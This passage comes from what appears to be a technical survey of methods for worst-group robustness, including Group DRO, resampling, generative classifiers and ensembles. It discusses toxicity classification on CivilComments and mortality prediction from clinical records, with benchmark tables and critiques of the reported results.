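Noisier labels may also explain some of the gap between groups, since annotators may disagree more about comments on certain identities. Training a model on one group alone would help separate the two explanations, but comments that mention Black people make up less than 4% of the training data, too few to train a good model. Passing doubtful comments to human moderators isn't a safe remedy. Koh and colleagues cite work showing that letting a classifier abstain on uncertain cases can further reduce accuracy in minority groups.

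### Group DRO step by step

Instead of the average loss, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, minimize the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \hat{L}_g(\theta)\;=\;\min_\theta\ \max_q\ \sum_g q_g\,\hat{L}_g(\theta)$$

Here L̂_g is the average training loss in group g, and q is any set of non-negative group weights that add up to 1. As with mixtures of hospitals, the least favourable weights all go to a single group, so the two sides are equal. The right-hand side suggests a practical algorithm, which alternates between raising the weights of groups with high losses and improving the model under the current weights:

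1. Pick a group g at random and draw a training example from it.
2. Compute the example's loss ℓ and multiply the group's weight by exp(η_q ℓ), where η_q is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce the loss on this example, multiplying the adjustment by the group's new weight.

In symbols, steps 2 and 4 are

$$q_g \leftarrow q_g\,e^{\eta_q \ell}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta_\theta\, q_g\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell$$

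In practice, each step uses a batch of examples. Suppose every batch covers three groups: harmless comments that don't mention Black people (A), harmless comments that do (B), and toxic comments (C). All three weights start at 33.3%, and η_q is 1, which is large enough to make the changes easy to see. The losses are invented.

| Update | Loss in A | Loss in B | Loss in C | New weight of A | New weight of B | New weight of C |
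|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 20.5% | 45.7% | 33.8% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 15.2% | 45.6% | 39.2% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 12.8% | 44.7% | 42.5% |

In the first update, the factors are e^0.1 = 1.11, e^0.9 = 2.46 and e^0.6 = 1.82. After dividing by their sum, 5.39, B has more than twice the weight of A. The model then improves on B and gets slightly worse on A and C. C now has the highest loss, so its weight rises while B's starts to fall. The weights depend on all the losses so far, which keeps them from jumping between groups. An earlier algorithm switched straight to the group with the highest average loss, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. For convex losses, they prove that the gradual version approaches the best possible worst-group loss at a rate of 1/√T after T steps. Neural networks have no such guarantee. The method adds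 less than 5% to training time.

### Why Group DRO needs regularization

A large network can fit every training example, including those in the smallest group. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, so Group DRO, which minimizes the highest group loss, has almost nothing left to improve. The network may still do badly on new examples from the smallest group because it has memorized the training examples.

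Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM and Group DRO on CelebA, where the task was to recognize blond hair and few of the blond people were men. After long training with ordinary settings, both methods classified at least 99.9% of the training images in every group correctly, but scored only 41.1% on the worst group at test time. The researchers then raised the penalty on large parameter values a thousandfold, so that neither method could fit all the training images. ERM lost training accuracy on the rare group and scored 37.8% on the worst group at test time, while Group DRO maintained its training accuracy on the rare group and scored 86.7%.

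For text, stopping early worked better than a stronger penalty. In MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the model decides whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. Words such as "never" are much more common in contradictions, so a model can learn to rely on them. After 20 passes through the data, worst-group accuracy was 65.7% for ERM and 66.4% for Group DRO. After three passes, it was 66.0% for ERM and 77.7% for Group DRO. Regularization isn't always essential. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photos with misleading backgrounds, Group DRO beat ERM by 17 points even with ordinary settings, and by more with stronger regularization.

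Models tend to overfit small groups more than large ones, so Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss of a group with 56 examples and 0.03 to that of a group with 3,500. On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

### How much of the gain comes from balancing?

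Resampling and reweighting are simpler remedies for unequal group sizes. Resampling draws examples from each group equally often, and reweighting multiplies each example's loss by the inverse of its group's share of the data. If one comment in ten is toxic, both make a toxic comment count nine times as much as a harmless one. Unlike Group DRO, neither accounts for how difficult each group is. On MultiNLI, resampling scored 64.8% on the worst group, lower than ERM, because training favored the rarest group at the expense of others.

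On CivilComments-WILDS, Koh and colleagues balanced either two groups (toxic and non-toxic comments) or four (the same two, each split by whether the comment mentions Black people). They averaged each result over five runs.

| Method | Groups | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Resampling | Two | 89.8% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | Two | 90.2% | 69.1% |
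| Resampling | Four | 89.2% | 66.2% |
| CORAL | Four | 88.7% | 65.6% |
| IRM | Four | 88.8% | 66.3% |
| Group DRO | Four | 89.9% | 70.0% |

Resampling by label alone accounts for 13.2 of the 14 points that separate ERM from the best Group DRO result. The remaining 0.8 points are within the variation between runs. The 2021 result is therefore good evidence that correcting the imbalance between toxic and harmless comments helps, but weak evidence that Group DRO fixed the association between identity and toxicity.

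The apparent success of CORAL and IRM here, after both failed on tumour slides, is due to their implementation also sampling equally from the four groups. The same sampling without either penalty did just as well, and tuning had selected the weakest available penalty for both methods.

Group DRO was clearly better than resampling when both used the four groups. With equal sampling, half of the sampled comments mention Black people, although such comments make up less than 4% of the data. Group DRO, however, can lower a group's weight once its loss has fallen. Balancing for one identity also shifted errors to others, such as harmless comments that mention LGBTQ people. Group DRO models that used all 512 combinations of label and identities performed similarly to the other Group DRO models.

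Group DRO didn't beat ERM on any of the other nine WILDS datasets, all of which involve new domains. On Camelyon17-WILDS, with hospitals as the groups, it scored 68.4% at the new hospital, compared with 70.3% for ERM. Group DRO gives more weight to the hardest training hospital, which adds no information about how slides from an unseen hospital will look.

### What happens without group labels

Group DRO needs someone to label the group of every training example. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested 20 methods with and without group labels. When the training data had no group labels, Group DRO and resampling used the toxic and non-toxic classes as groups. When the validation data also lacked group labels, the researchers chose models by accuracy on the worse of the two classes.

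| Method | No group labels | Labels for validation only | Labels for training and validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.2% | 63.2% | 63.7% |
| Group DRO | 61.5% | 69.5% | 70.6% |
| Resampling | 61.0% | 68.2% | 73.3% |
| Square-root reweighting | 68.6% | 70.1% | 71.7% |
| LISA | 65.8% | 66.1% | 73.7% |

(Square-root reweighting is a milder correction that uses the square root of each group's inverse share. LISA trains on blends of examples, with the same label or the same identity.)

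Without group labels, Group DRO did no better than ERM. It scored 1.7 points lower, a gap small enough to be chance. Labelling only the validation set raised its score by eight points, and labelling the training set as well added only one more, so Group DRO needed the labels mainly for model selection. Accuracy by class is not enough for that purpose, because two models can be equally accurate on harmless comments overall while one flags far more of those that mention Black people. Resampling gained more from training labels, which added another five points.

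Group DRO lost eight points on these comments when models were chosen by their worst class, which qualifies Yang and colleagues' conclusion that validation labels may be unnecessary. They based that conclusion on an average loss of less than two points across their 12 datasets. Choosing by overall accuracy is riskier. Across methods, it lost an average of 13.7 points on this dataset compared with the best possible stopping point, while choosing by the worst class lost 3.2.

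Labelling only the validation set takes much less work, because that set held about a seventh of the combined training and validation comments. Rough labels can also help. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on CelebA by replacing the person's sex with "wearing lipstick" and adding four irrelevant attributes. Group DRO still scored 78.9% on the original worst group, compared with 86.7% using the right attribute and 37.8% for ERM.

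With labels for validation only, Group DRO had higher worst-group accuracy than ERM but lower average accuracy (83.1% versus 85.4%). Of the comments it flagged, 52.0% were toxic, compared with 57.6% for ERM. A platform that removes flagged comments automatically might reasonably prefer the ERM model.

### Generative classifiers

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested generative classifiers on both subpopulation shift and domain generalization. A generative classifier learns the probability of a comment given its label and then uses Bayes' rule to choose between labels, whereas an ordinary classifier learns the probability of a label given the comment.

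For text, the researchers train a language model to predict each word, or piece of a word, from those before it, with a marker for "toxic" or "non-toxic" at the start. To classify a new comment, they run the model once with each marker and compute

$$\log p(x\mid y)=\sum_{i}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1},y)$$

where x_i is the i-th piece of text and y is the label. They choose the label that makes the whole comment more probable.

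An ordinary classifier can reach a low loss on most comments by using a few telling words, and further training then does little to make it learn from the rest of the text. A generative classifier has to predict every word. It can still use mentions of an identity as evidence of toxicity, because they are more common in toxic comments, but it has to weigh them against the rest of the comment.

The models in the table started from random parameters, and the researchers used no group or hospital labels to train or select them. For images, the generative classifier was a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures.

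| Method | Comments, average | Comments, worst group | Tumours, training hospitals | Tumours, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 90.6% | 53.3% | 95.2% | 78.3% |
| Class balancing | 90.1% | 58.1% | 95.2% | 78.3% |
| Generative classifier | 79.8% | 61.4% | 98.3% | 90.8% |

On tumour slides, the generative classifier was better at both old and new hospitals. On comments, it gained 8.1 points in the worst group but lost 10.8 on average, a loss that would be hard to accept in a moderation system. Class balancing achieved more than half of that worst-group gain and lowered the average by only half a point, but it had no effect on the tumour slides because their classes were already balanced.

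### Inferred groups, group shares and ensembles

Group labels can be expensive or scarce, so *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) infers groups during training. It averages the features of each class to form a prototype. An example's margin is its similarity to its own class's prototype minus its similarity to the other class's prototype. A harmless comment about Black people might have a similarity of 0.6 to the non-toxic prototype and 0.7 to the toxic one, giving a margin of −0.1. *ProME* splits the training data at the median margin and applies an IRM penalty across the two halves. The low half should contain more of the examples that contradict a shortcut.

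ProME then keeps several versions of the network from different points in training. It fits a new final layer to each, using validation data balanced by group, and selects the version with the best worst-group accuracy after refitting, since a network with good features can score poorly because of its original final layer. Wang and colleagues report an average worst-group accuracy of 87.0% across their benchmarks, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to labels. That average combines comments with image datasets, where scores are usually much higher, and the earlier results come from papers with different protocols, so it provides little evidence about the gain on comments.

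Developers who can choose which comments to collect may not need equal groups. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified model with four groups and normally distributed features. They calculated accuracy for 117,649 different mixes of training data. Equal shares gave an average accuracy across groups of 92.1%, but a tenth of the mixes, including some far from equal, reached at least 91.8%. Their formula for accuracy also shows which change in the mix would raise accuracy fastest, which is often not a step towards equal shares. The result is consistent with the 2021 experiments on comments, where forcing four groups to be equal was worse than balancing two.

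Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, leave the trained models alone and choose how to combine their predictions. They first set an acceptable loss τ for the usual mix of labels. They then look for the combination with the lowest fragility κ, which is the smallest number that satisfies

$$R(w,q)\;\le\;\tau+\kappa\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\Vert\,q_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{for every label mix } q$$

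Here w is the set of model weights, R is the expected loss, q_ref is the usual mix, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from q_ref. Suppose a combination has a loss of 0.1 on harmless comments and 0.6 on toxic ones. With 10% toxic comments, its expected loss is 0.15, below a target of 0.20. If a third of comments were toxic, the loss would be 0.267 and the divergence 0.20. Dividing the excess over the target, 0.067, by the divergence gives 0.33. This is about the highest ratio for any mix, so the fragility is about 0.33.

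Cetinkaya and colleagues report that their ensemble outperforms Group DRO and IRM in tests that include CivilComments. But their guarantee covers only changes in the share of toxic comments, and assumes the loss on toxic comments and the loss on harmless comments both stay fixed. If more of the harmless comments mentioned Black people, the loss on harmless comments would rise, so protecting against that change still requires accounting for identity groups.

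### Which scores are comparable?

The worst-group scores from 2021, 2023 and 2025 can't be ranked directly against each other. Koh and colleagues used a pretrained DistilBERT, Yang and colleagues used a pretrained BERT, which is larger, and Li and colleagues trained their model from scratch. The 2023 test set also differs. Its 71,854 cases equal the combined size of the original sixteen groups, which suggests that it leaves out comments that mention no identity and counts the others once for each identity they mention. This would help explain why ERM's average was 85.4% in 2023 and 92.2% in 2021.

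Comparing each method with ERM in the same study is safer. The best gain over ERM was 14.0 points in 2021 with group labels and 10.0 in 2023 with full labels. Without group labels, the best gain was 5.4 points in 2023 and 8.1 in 2025. LISA had the highest worst-group accuracy in any of these comparisons, 73.7%, which means it still misclassified more than a quarter of the comments in that group.

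## Predicting death and other outcomes across patient groups

When an outcome is rare, worst-group accuracy can depend mostly on how readily a model predicts that outcome. In a 2023 test on clinical notes, a network trained with ERM made correct predictions for 91.1% of patients but identified only 24.2% of the deaths in its worst group. Methods that give deaths more weight raised that share to as much as 73.1%, but they produced far more false alarms and did not rank patients by risk any better. In a 2021 study of health records that grouped patients by age, sex or race but not by outcome, training for the worst group rarely beat ERM.

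### Predicting death from word counts

The notes task, MIMICNotes, is part of SubpopBench, the benchmark that Yang and colleagues introduced in *Change is Hard*. Its patients come from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. The model receives the notes from a patient's first 48 hours and predicts whether the patient will die.

The notes reach the model as 5,000 numbers known as TF-IDF weights. In the basic version, a word's weight is

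$$w=(\text{times the word occurs in this patient's notes})\times\log\frac{\text{number of patients}}{\text{number whose notes contain the word}}$$

A word that appears in every patient's notes has a weight of zero, because log 1 = 0. A word that appears in the notes of one patient in a hundred has a weight of 4.6 per occurrence. The system is much simpler than a language model, since it keeps little of the word order and its classifier is a small three-layer network.

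The 16,149 training patients fall into four groups by sex and whether they died. The largest group has 8,359 patients (51.8%) and the smallest has 676 (4.2%). These are almost certainly the men who survived and the women who died, because MIMIC-III has more men than women. The published shares imply that between 9% and 10% of each sex died.

The table shows test results for methods that had no access to patients' sex, so Group DRO and reweighting used deaths and survivors as the groups. Balanced softmax is a loss function that corrects for how common each outcome is. Classifier retraining first trains the network normally, then refits only its final layer on equal numbers of deaths and survivors. Precision is the share of predicted deaths that occurred, and calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

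| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Precision for deaths | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 91.1% | 24.2% | 60.3% | 2.2% | 0.852 |
| Group DRO | 83.2% | 62.6% | 33.7% | 13.8% | 0.851 |
| Reweighting | 82.7% | 65.5% | 31.7% | 15.9% | 0.852 |
| Balanced softmax | 76.9% | 73.1% | 26.5% | 23.5% | 0.854 |
| Classifier retraining | 77.8% | 73.1% | 26.7% | 23.0% | 0.843 |
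| CVaR-DRO | 90.2% | 0.0% | none predicted | 40.2% | 0.716 |

The summary table in the same paper lists very different worst-group accuracies for this dataset: 80.4% for ERM, about 84% for several reweighting methods and 65.6% for CVaR-DRO. Those figures can't be right, because a method's worst-group accuracy can't exceed its average accuracy across groups. In the detailed results, that average over the four groups was 62.2% for ERM and at most 76.6% for any method. The summary figures look more like AUCs, though the paper doesn't describe them that way. The summary table has a similar problem with CXRMultisite, a chest X-ray dataset, where it lists 50.1% for ERM and the detailed results list 0.0%.

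### A rare outcome, not a difference between the sexes

A model that predicted survival for everyone would be right 90.2% of the time, so ERM's average accuracy of 91.1% is barely an improvement. Its average and class-balanced accuracies together imply that it recognized about 27% of all deaths. Its accuracy on the worst group was only slightly lower, at 24.2%, so it missed most deaths in both sexes.

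Information about sex also did little to help. When Yang and colleagues balanced all four groups, the score for resampling rose from 67.1% to 68.0%, and the score for reweighting fell from 65.5% to 60.5%. They chose those models by their test scores, which should have inflated the results.

Balanced softmax shows where the large gains come from. During training, it multiplies each outcome's score by the number of patients n_y who had that outcome:

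$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{n_y\,e^{s_y(x)}}{\sum_k n_k\,e^{s_k(x)}}$$

At test time, balanced softmax leaves out the class counts n. The model then predicts death whenever a patient's risk is above the average, here about 10%, instead of above 50%. ERM and balanced softmax have almost the same AUC, so they rank patients about equally well. Lowering ERM's cut-off to 10% would probably have raised its worst-group accuracy by a similar amount without retraining.

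CVaR-DRO failed for a different reason. It minimizes the average loss over the hardest cases, for example the tenth of patients with the highest loss, without knowing their groups. Suppose a tenth of patients die and a model gives everyone a 10% risk of death. The patients who die each have a loss of 2.3, and the method counts only their losses. Giving everyone a 50% risk lowers those losses to 0.69, so the method favors models that make no confident predictions. The results match this explanation. Accuracy was 90.2% and calibration error was 40.2%, so average confidence was about 50%, and the model put every patient's risk of death just below 50%.

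### Core features, attributes and class frequency

Yang and colleagues describe each input as a combination of core features, which indicate the label wherever the data come from, and attributes, such as sex or hospital, whose link to the label may vary. Bayes' rule then splits a prediction into three factors:

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\times\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\times P(y)$$

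Suppose 10% of patients die, and notes describe organ failure for 40% of those who die but only 10% of all patients. The first factor is 4 and the last is 0.1, so a patient whose notes describe organ failure has a 40% risk of death. Now suppose one ward uses a note template. Among patients with organ failure, the template appears for 60% of those who die and 40% overall. The middle factor is 1.5, which raises the risk to 60%. If the template has no link to death at the next hospital, the correct factor there is 1, and a model that has learned 1.5 will overestimate the risk.

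The paper treats the first factor as constant between training and test, which isn't quite true when the death rate changes, because P(x_core) changes too. If half of all patients died, multiplying 4 by 0.5 would give a probability of 200%. Using odds, as in the example of the rude phrase, avoids this problem. Organ failure multiplies the odds of death by six at any death rate, so if half of all patients died, the risk for those with organ failure would be 86%.

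The framework leads to four basic types of shift:

- Spurious correlation: an attribute predicts the label in training but not at test time, like the ward template.
- Attribute imbalance: some attribute values are much rarer than others in training but not at test time, for example if few of the training patients are women.
- Class imbalance: one label is much rarer than another in training but not at test time, like death in MIMICNotes.
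- Attribute generalization: some attribute values never occur in training, such as a new hospital.

Real datasets often combine several types, so Yang and colleagues measured each one. For spurious correlation they used normalized mutual information between attribute and label, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. For the two kinds of imbalance they used normalized entropy, which is 1 when all values are equally common. With two outcomes and a death rate of p, this is

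$$H=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

In MIMICNotes, the mutual information between sex and death is below 0.0001, compared with 0.67 between bird type and background in Waterbirds. The entropy is 0.99 for sex and 0.45 for death. By these measures, the only substantial problem in MIMICNotes is class imbalance.

### Attributes that never occur in training

Under the WILDS definition, subpopulation shift requires every test domain to appear in training, so attribute generalization, which tests on unseen attribute values, doesn't qualify. If each attribute value is a domain, testing only on unseen values is domain generalization, while testing on both seen and unseen values mixes the two settings.

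SubpopBench has examples of both. In Living17, the model learns to recognize 17 classes of living things from some subclasses and is tested on others. In ImageNetBG, the test images have backgrounds that didn't occur in training. NICO++ is a mixture because all six of its contexts, such as grass and water, occur in training, but some combinations of context and object don't.

To see what balancing can achieve, Yang and colleagues split each network into its feature extractor and its final classifier, then trained one part with balanced data and the other normally. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM, in percentage points, averaged over the datasets of each type.

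| Type of shift | Balanced feature training | Balanced classifier training |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute generalization | −0.4 | −0.4 |

For spurious correlation and class imbalance, ERM evidently learns good enough features, but the final classifier combines them badly. Balancing can't help with attribute generalization, because a group with no training examples can't be given more weight.

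Yang and colleagues conclude that existing methods have made no progress on this last type, though individual scores are a little more mixed. Classifier retraining with reweighting raised accuracy on Living17 from 27.7% to 33.1%, but it scored lower than ERM on NICO++ (33.3% versus 35.0%). The 17 classes in Living17 are equally common, so the gain there presumably came from the second round of training and not from balancing.

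More varied pretraining helped more on NICO++, where the worst-group accuracy of one ERM network rose from 33.3% to 50.0% when its pretraining set grew from 1.2 million photos to 14 million. The larger set may well have contained the missing combinations, so that they were no longer new to the model. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, the same change raised one network's score from 40.4% to 47.5% but lowered another's from 59.2% to 45.3%. Everyday photos are probably less useful preparation for reading X-rays.

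### Choosing when to stop training

Overall accuracy is a poor guide for selecting a model when deaths are rare, because it hardly changes as the model learns to recognize them. The table shows the average loss in worst-group accuracy, in percentage points, for the stopping rules Yang and colleagues tested, compared with the best possible stopping point.

| Stop at the point with the | MIMICNotes | CXRMultisite | All 12 datasets |
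|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 0.1 | 6.9 | 2.4 |
| Highest balanced accuracy | 2.3 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Highest AUC | 10.0 | 10.0 | 6.7 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 19.9 | 8.2 | 10.2 |

On MIMICNotes, choosing a model by worst-class accuracy works almost perfectly. The worst group is patients of one sex who died, and the model identifies deaths about equally well in both sexes, so accuracy on all deaths closely approximates accuracy on that group. Worst-class accuracy also requires only the outcomes, which developers already have. Choosing by AUC lost 10 points because AUC measures only how models rank patients, and two models with the same ranking can differ greatly in how many patients they place above the cut-off.

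CXRMultisite shows when this substitute fails. The task is to detect pneumonia, and the researchers selected the images so that 90% of the patients with pneumonia came from a Boston hospital and 90% of those without it came from Stanford. A model that only identified the hospital would be right about 90% of each class but wrong about every patient with pneumonia at Stanford and every patient without it in Boston. Balanced softmax came very close to this, with a class-balanced accuracy of 90.0% and a worst-group accuracy of 0.5%.

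No rule based on the two classes can detect such a model. With hospital labels, the best method reached 27.8% in the worst group. This is still poor, but it shows that the labels contained useful information. Developers can therefore omit group labels from the validation set only if they have good reason to think that the attribute and the outcome are nearly unrelated.

### False alarms and the limits of worst-group accuracy

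The improvement on MIMICNotes has a considerable cost. The table converts the published rates into counts for 1,000 test patients, of whom 98 die.

| Method | Predicted deaths | Deaths recognized | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 43 | 26 | 17 |
| Balanced softmax | 283 | 75 | 208 |

Balanced softmax correctly predicts 49 more deaths but raises 191 more false alarms, about four for each additional death it predicts. Worst-group accuracy doesn't show this tradeoff because, when the groups combine sex and outcome, it is the lowest of four accuracies, each calculated for patients of one sex who either died or survived. False alarms lower accuracy only among survivors, who are so numerous that 208 false alarms still leave it at 77%.

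Precision depends on the death rate as well:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

Here r is the share of deaths recognized, f is the share of survivors wrongly flagged, and π is the death rate. With r at 76% and f at 23%, precision is about 27% when one patient in ten dies and 77% when half do, while worst-group accuracy would stay the same. This makes worst-group accuracy useful when the death rate at the next hospital is unknown, but staff who respond to the alarms need to know the precision.

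Across datasets, Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, which is the precision for the class where it is lowest. They call this trade-off fundamental, and it is for a fixed ranking of patients, because lowering the cut-off for predicting death identifies more of the patients who die but generally makes each prediction of death less reliable. A model that ranked patients better could improve both measures, so the pattern partly reflects how little the tested methods changed the ranking.

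The poor calibration is easier to fix. If 9.5% of training patients die, balanced softmax gives a patient with a true risk of 20% a predicted risk of about 70%. Multiplying the predicted odds by the training odds of death recovers the 20%. A hospital can then choose its own cut-off. If missing a death is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it should flag patients whose risk exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, which is close to the cut-off balanced softmax already uses. If a flag leads to an invasive treatment, a much higher cut-off may be appropriate.

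Robust training can also worsen how well a model ranks patients by risk. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) tests models that predict how long patients will survive. In its simulation, a minority group makes up 5% of the 3,000 training cases and 20% of the test cases. Performance is measured by the C-index, the share of comparable pairs in which the model gives the higher risk to the patient whose event comes first. Each robust method raised the worst group's C-index at some settings, but this lowered the overall C-index. The C-index does not depend on a threshold, so changing the threshold would not remove this trade-off.

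### Health records grouped by age, sex and race

In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested whether such methods help when the groups don't depend on the outcome. Their five prediction tasks used structured records, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and vital signs, instead of notes.

| Database | Patients | Information available | Outcomes |
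|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 212,140 | Records from before admission | Death in hospital, a stay of at least seven days, readmission within 30 days |
| MIMIC-III | 21,139 | First 48 hours of intensive care | Death in hospital |
| eICU | 30,680 | First 48 hours of intensive care | Death in hospital |

Pfohl and colleagues used the same number of eICU patients as the 2021 domain generalization study. That study held out a whole region, whereas Pfohl and colleagues held out a random quarter of the patients in each database and scored the model separately by age band, sex, and race or ethnicity. Every group therefore appeared in training, so this is a test of subpopulation shift.

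They compared ordinary ERM on all patients with four alternatives:

- Separate models: train one model per group on that group's patients alone.
- Balanced sampling: draw equal numbers from each group in every batch.
- Worst-case selection: choose the settings and stopping point by the loss or AUC of the worst group.
- Group DRO: give more weight to groups where the model does badly, in five versions.

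The versions of Group DRO differ in how they identify the groups on which the model performs badly, which matters because death rates vary between groups. At Stanford, 0.69% of patients under 30 died, compared with 4.08% of those aged 75 to 89. A model that predicted only each group's death rate would have an average loss of 0.041 in the youngest group and 0.171 in the oldest. Standard Group DRO would therefore give more weight to older patients even if the model were equally informative for both groups. One version subtracts this baseline from each group's loss, and two others add an adjustment for group size. The fifth replaces the loss in the weight update with one minus the group's AUC.

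### How rarely worst-case training helped

For deaths at Stanford, ERM had an AUC of 0.827. Few of the alternatives improved on it for any group, and the exceptions were small:

- Balanced sampling lowered the calibration error for Black patients by 0.0035, from 0.0065.
- Separate models lowered it by about 0.003 in each of the two youngest age bands.
- Group DRO lowered it by 0.0037 for patients aged 75 to 89.
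- Choosing by worst-case AUC raised the overall AUC by about 0.007 but left the worst group's AUC no better.

That last approach also raised the AUC for women by 0.007 and for patients of "other" race or ethnicity by 0.013. When the groups were age bands, Group DRO made predictions worse for some younger patients, especially in the version based on AUC.

Even these exceptions may be partly due to chance. With 13 groups, three metrics and six alternative procedures, this task alone involves 234 comparisons with ERM. If none of the procedures made any difference, about six comparisons would show an improvement at the usual 95% confidence level. Pfohl and colleagues describe about nine improvements. The comparisons overlap, so this is only a rough check.

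Results on the other tasks were similar. Separate models and some versions of Group DRO improved the overall calibration of predictions about long stays, but no method beat ERM at predicting readmission. In both intensive-care databases, ERM had the best overall performance, the best worst-case performance and the best performance in each group.

The comparison was slightly unfair to Group DRO. Pfohl and colleagues gave it the network size, learning rate and dropout that had worked best for ERM, whereas Sagawa and colleagues had found that Group DRO often needs much stronger regularization. Pfohl and colleagues did tune the settings specific to Group DRO and when to stop training. They also point out that their models and most of their datasets were large, and that they considered only one attribute at a time. Benefits might appear with smaller models or datasets, or for groups defined by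 several attributes, such as older Black women.

### Why the grouping changes the result

Pfohl and colleagues don't test a cause, but the way they define groups offers a likely explanation. The Stanford model receives each patient's age, sex and race along with the medical record, so it can learn a different relation between record and risk for each group. If one model f has the lowest possible loss in every group, it also minimizes

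$$\sum_g q_g L_g(f)$$

for any set of positive weights q_g. Giving one group more weight doesn't change the best model. It can only affect how well the network approximates that model from limited data.

When groups are defined partly by the outcome, however, two women with identical notes may belong to different groups because one survives and the other dies, and the model can't distinguish them. Predicting death for both improves accuracy in one group and lowers it in the other. The group weights then determine the cut-off for predicting death, which is why reweighting had such a large effect on MIMICNotes.

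Results on MIMIC-CXR, another chest X-ray dataset in SubpopBench, fit this explanation. Its groups combine race, sex and whether the X-ray has any abnormal finding. Without race and sex labels, no method beat ERM's worst-group accuracy of 68.6% by more than 0.1 points. With them, Group DRO reached 74.4%, compared with 68.9% for ERM. Because the groups are partly defined by the label the model predicts, part of that gain could come from moving the cut-off differently for different patients.

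Kim and colleagues identify another condition under which group weights should matter. They show that under ordinary training, imbalance can create a spurious correlation, and that a stronger spurious correlation can widen the gap in error between groups. Older patients at Stanford have a higher risk of death, but age is a genuine predictor rather than a spurious one, so a method that suppressed it would discard useful information.

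### More patients or better information?

Pfohl and colleagues recommend collecting more data from groups for which a model performs poorly, or new kinds of data that make the outcome easier to predict. They didn't test either approach, so their advice is based on the failure of the alternatives. It is still plausible because reweighting adds no information. Their results also help show which kind of data each group might need. The table gives ERM's results for deaths at Stanford, with the number of deaths calculated from the published rates.

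| Age | Patients | Deaths | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 24,638 | 170 | 0.73 |
| 30–44 | 47,177 | 289 | 0.89 |
| 45–54 | 28,847 | 516 | 0.82 |
| 55–64 | 37,717 | 947 | 0.82 |
| 65–74 | 38,555 | 1,122 | 0.79 |
| 75–89 | 35,206 | 1,436 | 0.73 |

The youngest and oldest patients share the lowest AUC, but probably for different reasons. Only 170 patients under 30 died, so the model has few deaths to learn from in this group, and more patients might help. The group's small test set also gives its AUC a wide 95% interval, from 0.64 to 0.80, so the true AUC might not be unusually low.

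The oldest group has more deaths than any other, so a shortage of examples probably doesn't explain its low AUC. Many of these patients have long medical histories, and records from before admission may not show who is seriously ill on arrival. Measurements taken at admission would probably help more than thousands more records like these. Group size doesn't explain the other differences either. White patients are by far the largest racial group but have the lowest AUC, at 0.80. The model also does worse for men (0.78) than for women (0.85), although more men died.

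Some of these differences may come from the metric. A group's AUC tends to be higher when its members vary widely in risk. Patients aged 30 to 44 may include many healthy women admitted to give birth and a few seriously ill people, and the two groups are easy to rank by risk. A lower AUC among people in their eighties doesn't necessarily mean the model uses their records badly.

Researchers can also group patients by what information is available about them. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) groups patients by which tests their doctors ordered and trains with Group DRO. The share of patients in each group can change as medical practice changes, even if the patients stay the same. For a group with few tests, ordering one more might reduce prediction errors that extra weight in training could not.

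A developer collecting more records must choose which patient groups to collect them from. Pan and colleagues varied the mix of training data and found that mixes that gave higher accuracy, averaged equally over the groups, also tended to give higher worst-group accuracy and a smaller gap between the best and worst groups. Choosing data well may avoid some of the trade-off that comes with reweighting. Before collecting anything, the developer can train on a quarter, half and all of a group's existing records. If the group's score is still rising when all the records are used, more patients are likely to help. If it has levelled off, the money is better spent on new measurements.

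## Chest X-ray models that are fair at one hospital and unfair at the next

A chest X-ray model can miss disease equally often in men and women at the hospital that supplied its training data, but more often in women elsewhere. In a 2024 study of 3,456 models trained on X-rays from Boston, the models that ranked patients best in Boston also tended to do so at other hospitals. Fairness was much less predictable, and in five of 16 comparisons, the models with the smallest gaps between patient groups in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere.

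### Missed diagnoses and false alarms

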